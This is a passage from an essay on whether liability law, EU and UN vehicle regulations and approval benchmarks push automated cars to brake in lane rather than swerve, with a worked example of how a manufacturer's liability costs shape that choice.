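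The same test applies to a car that never swerves. At 100 km/h, with a stationary obstacle 30 m ahead, it will hit the obstacle even if the next lane is empty. An injured passenger could point to production cars that steer automatically and ask why this one did not. As such systems become common, it will be harder to defend a rule of always braking.

Written weights could hurt a company in front of a jury. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California court upheld punitive damages over the Pinto's fuel tank and condemned Ford for balancing lives against profits. A planner that compares the risk to one person with the risk to another isn't balancing lives against profits, but a lawyer could still show the jury a line of code that assigns a numerical weight to a motorcyclist. Hiding the weights inside a neural network would avoid that line of code but make it harder for the company to show that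 it had considered the rider at all.

Evidence will be easier to obtain in the EU. The 2022 regulation requires vehicles to record when an emergency response started, whether the car intentionally crossed a lane marking shortly before, and, where appropriate, the reason. It doesn't require a record of the alternatives that the planner rejected, which a court would need to judge the choice. A new EU directive expressly treats software as a product and lets courts order disclosure of evidence and sometimes presume a defect when the technical details are too hard to prove. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

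### Do these rules favour braking?

Hölzer thinks both Regulation 157 and section 1e support braking as the default, because a swerve is justified only if the car can reliably predict that it will reduce harm. Leaving the lane involves people whose behaviour the car can't control. Hölzer adds that many dilemmas would begin with somebody breaking the law, and that it seems wrong for a law-abiding person to be harmed as a result. In Bigman and Gray's survey, 53.1 per cent preferred to spare the people who had followed the rules, even when they could choose to treat everyone equally.

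On this view, braking is rightly easier to defend in court, and a legal preference for it encourages companies to choose the manoeuvre that is usually safest when information is poor.

The opposing view is that blame and harm can differ widely. In the crate case, nearly all of the 0.008 risk from braking comes from a rear-end collision, for which the driver behind is generally at fault in law, while blame for the 0.007 risk from swerving would fall mainly on the automated vehicle's side. Suppose the vehicle's maker had to pay for a fifth of the harm from braking and all of the harm from swerving. A maker that minimised its expected liability costs would then have the vehicle brake whenever the total risk from braking was below 0.035, five times the risk from swerving. It would also have little financial reason to make the vehicle brake more gently when a truck is tailgating.

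The legal texts do not require a bias toward braking. The EU regulation names evasive steering alongside braking, Regulation 157 requires a car to avoid a collision when it safely can, and section 1e starts from reducing harm. The bias comes more from benchmarks that involve only braking and from the way courts assign blame afterwards. Braking in lane is a fairly good way to minimise harm on a town street with people on the pavement, but a poor one on a fast road when the car is too close to stop and has good evidence that the next lane is empty. An approval test that included the fast-road case would give manufacturers a legal reason to design cars that steer.
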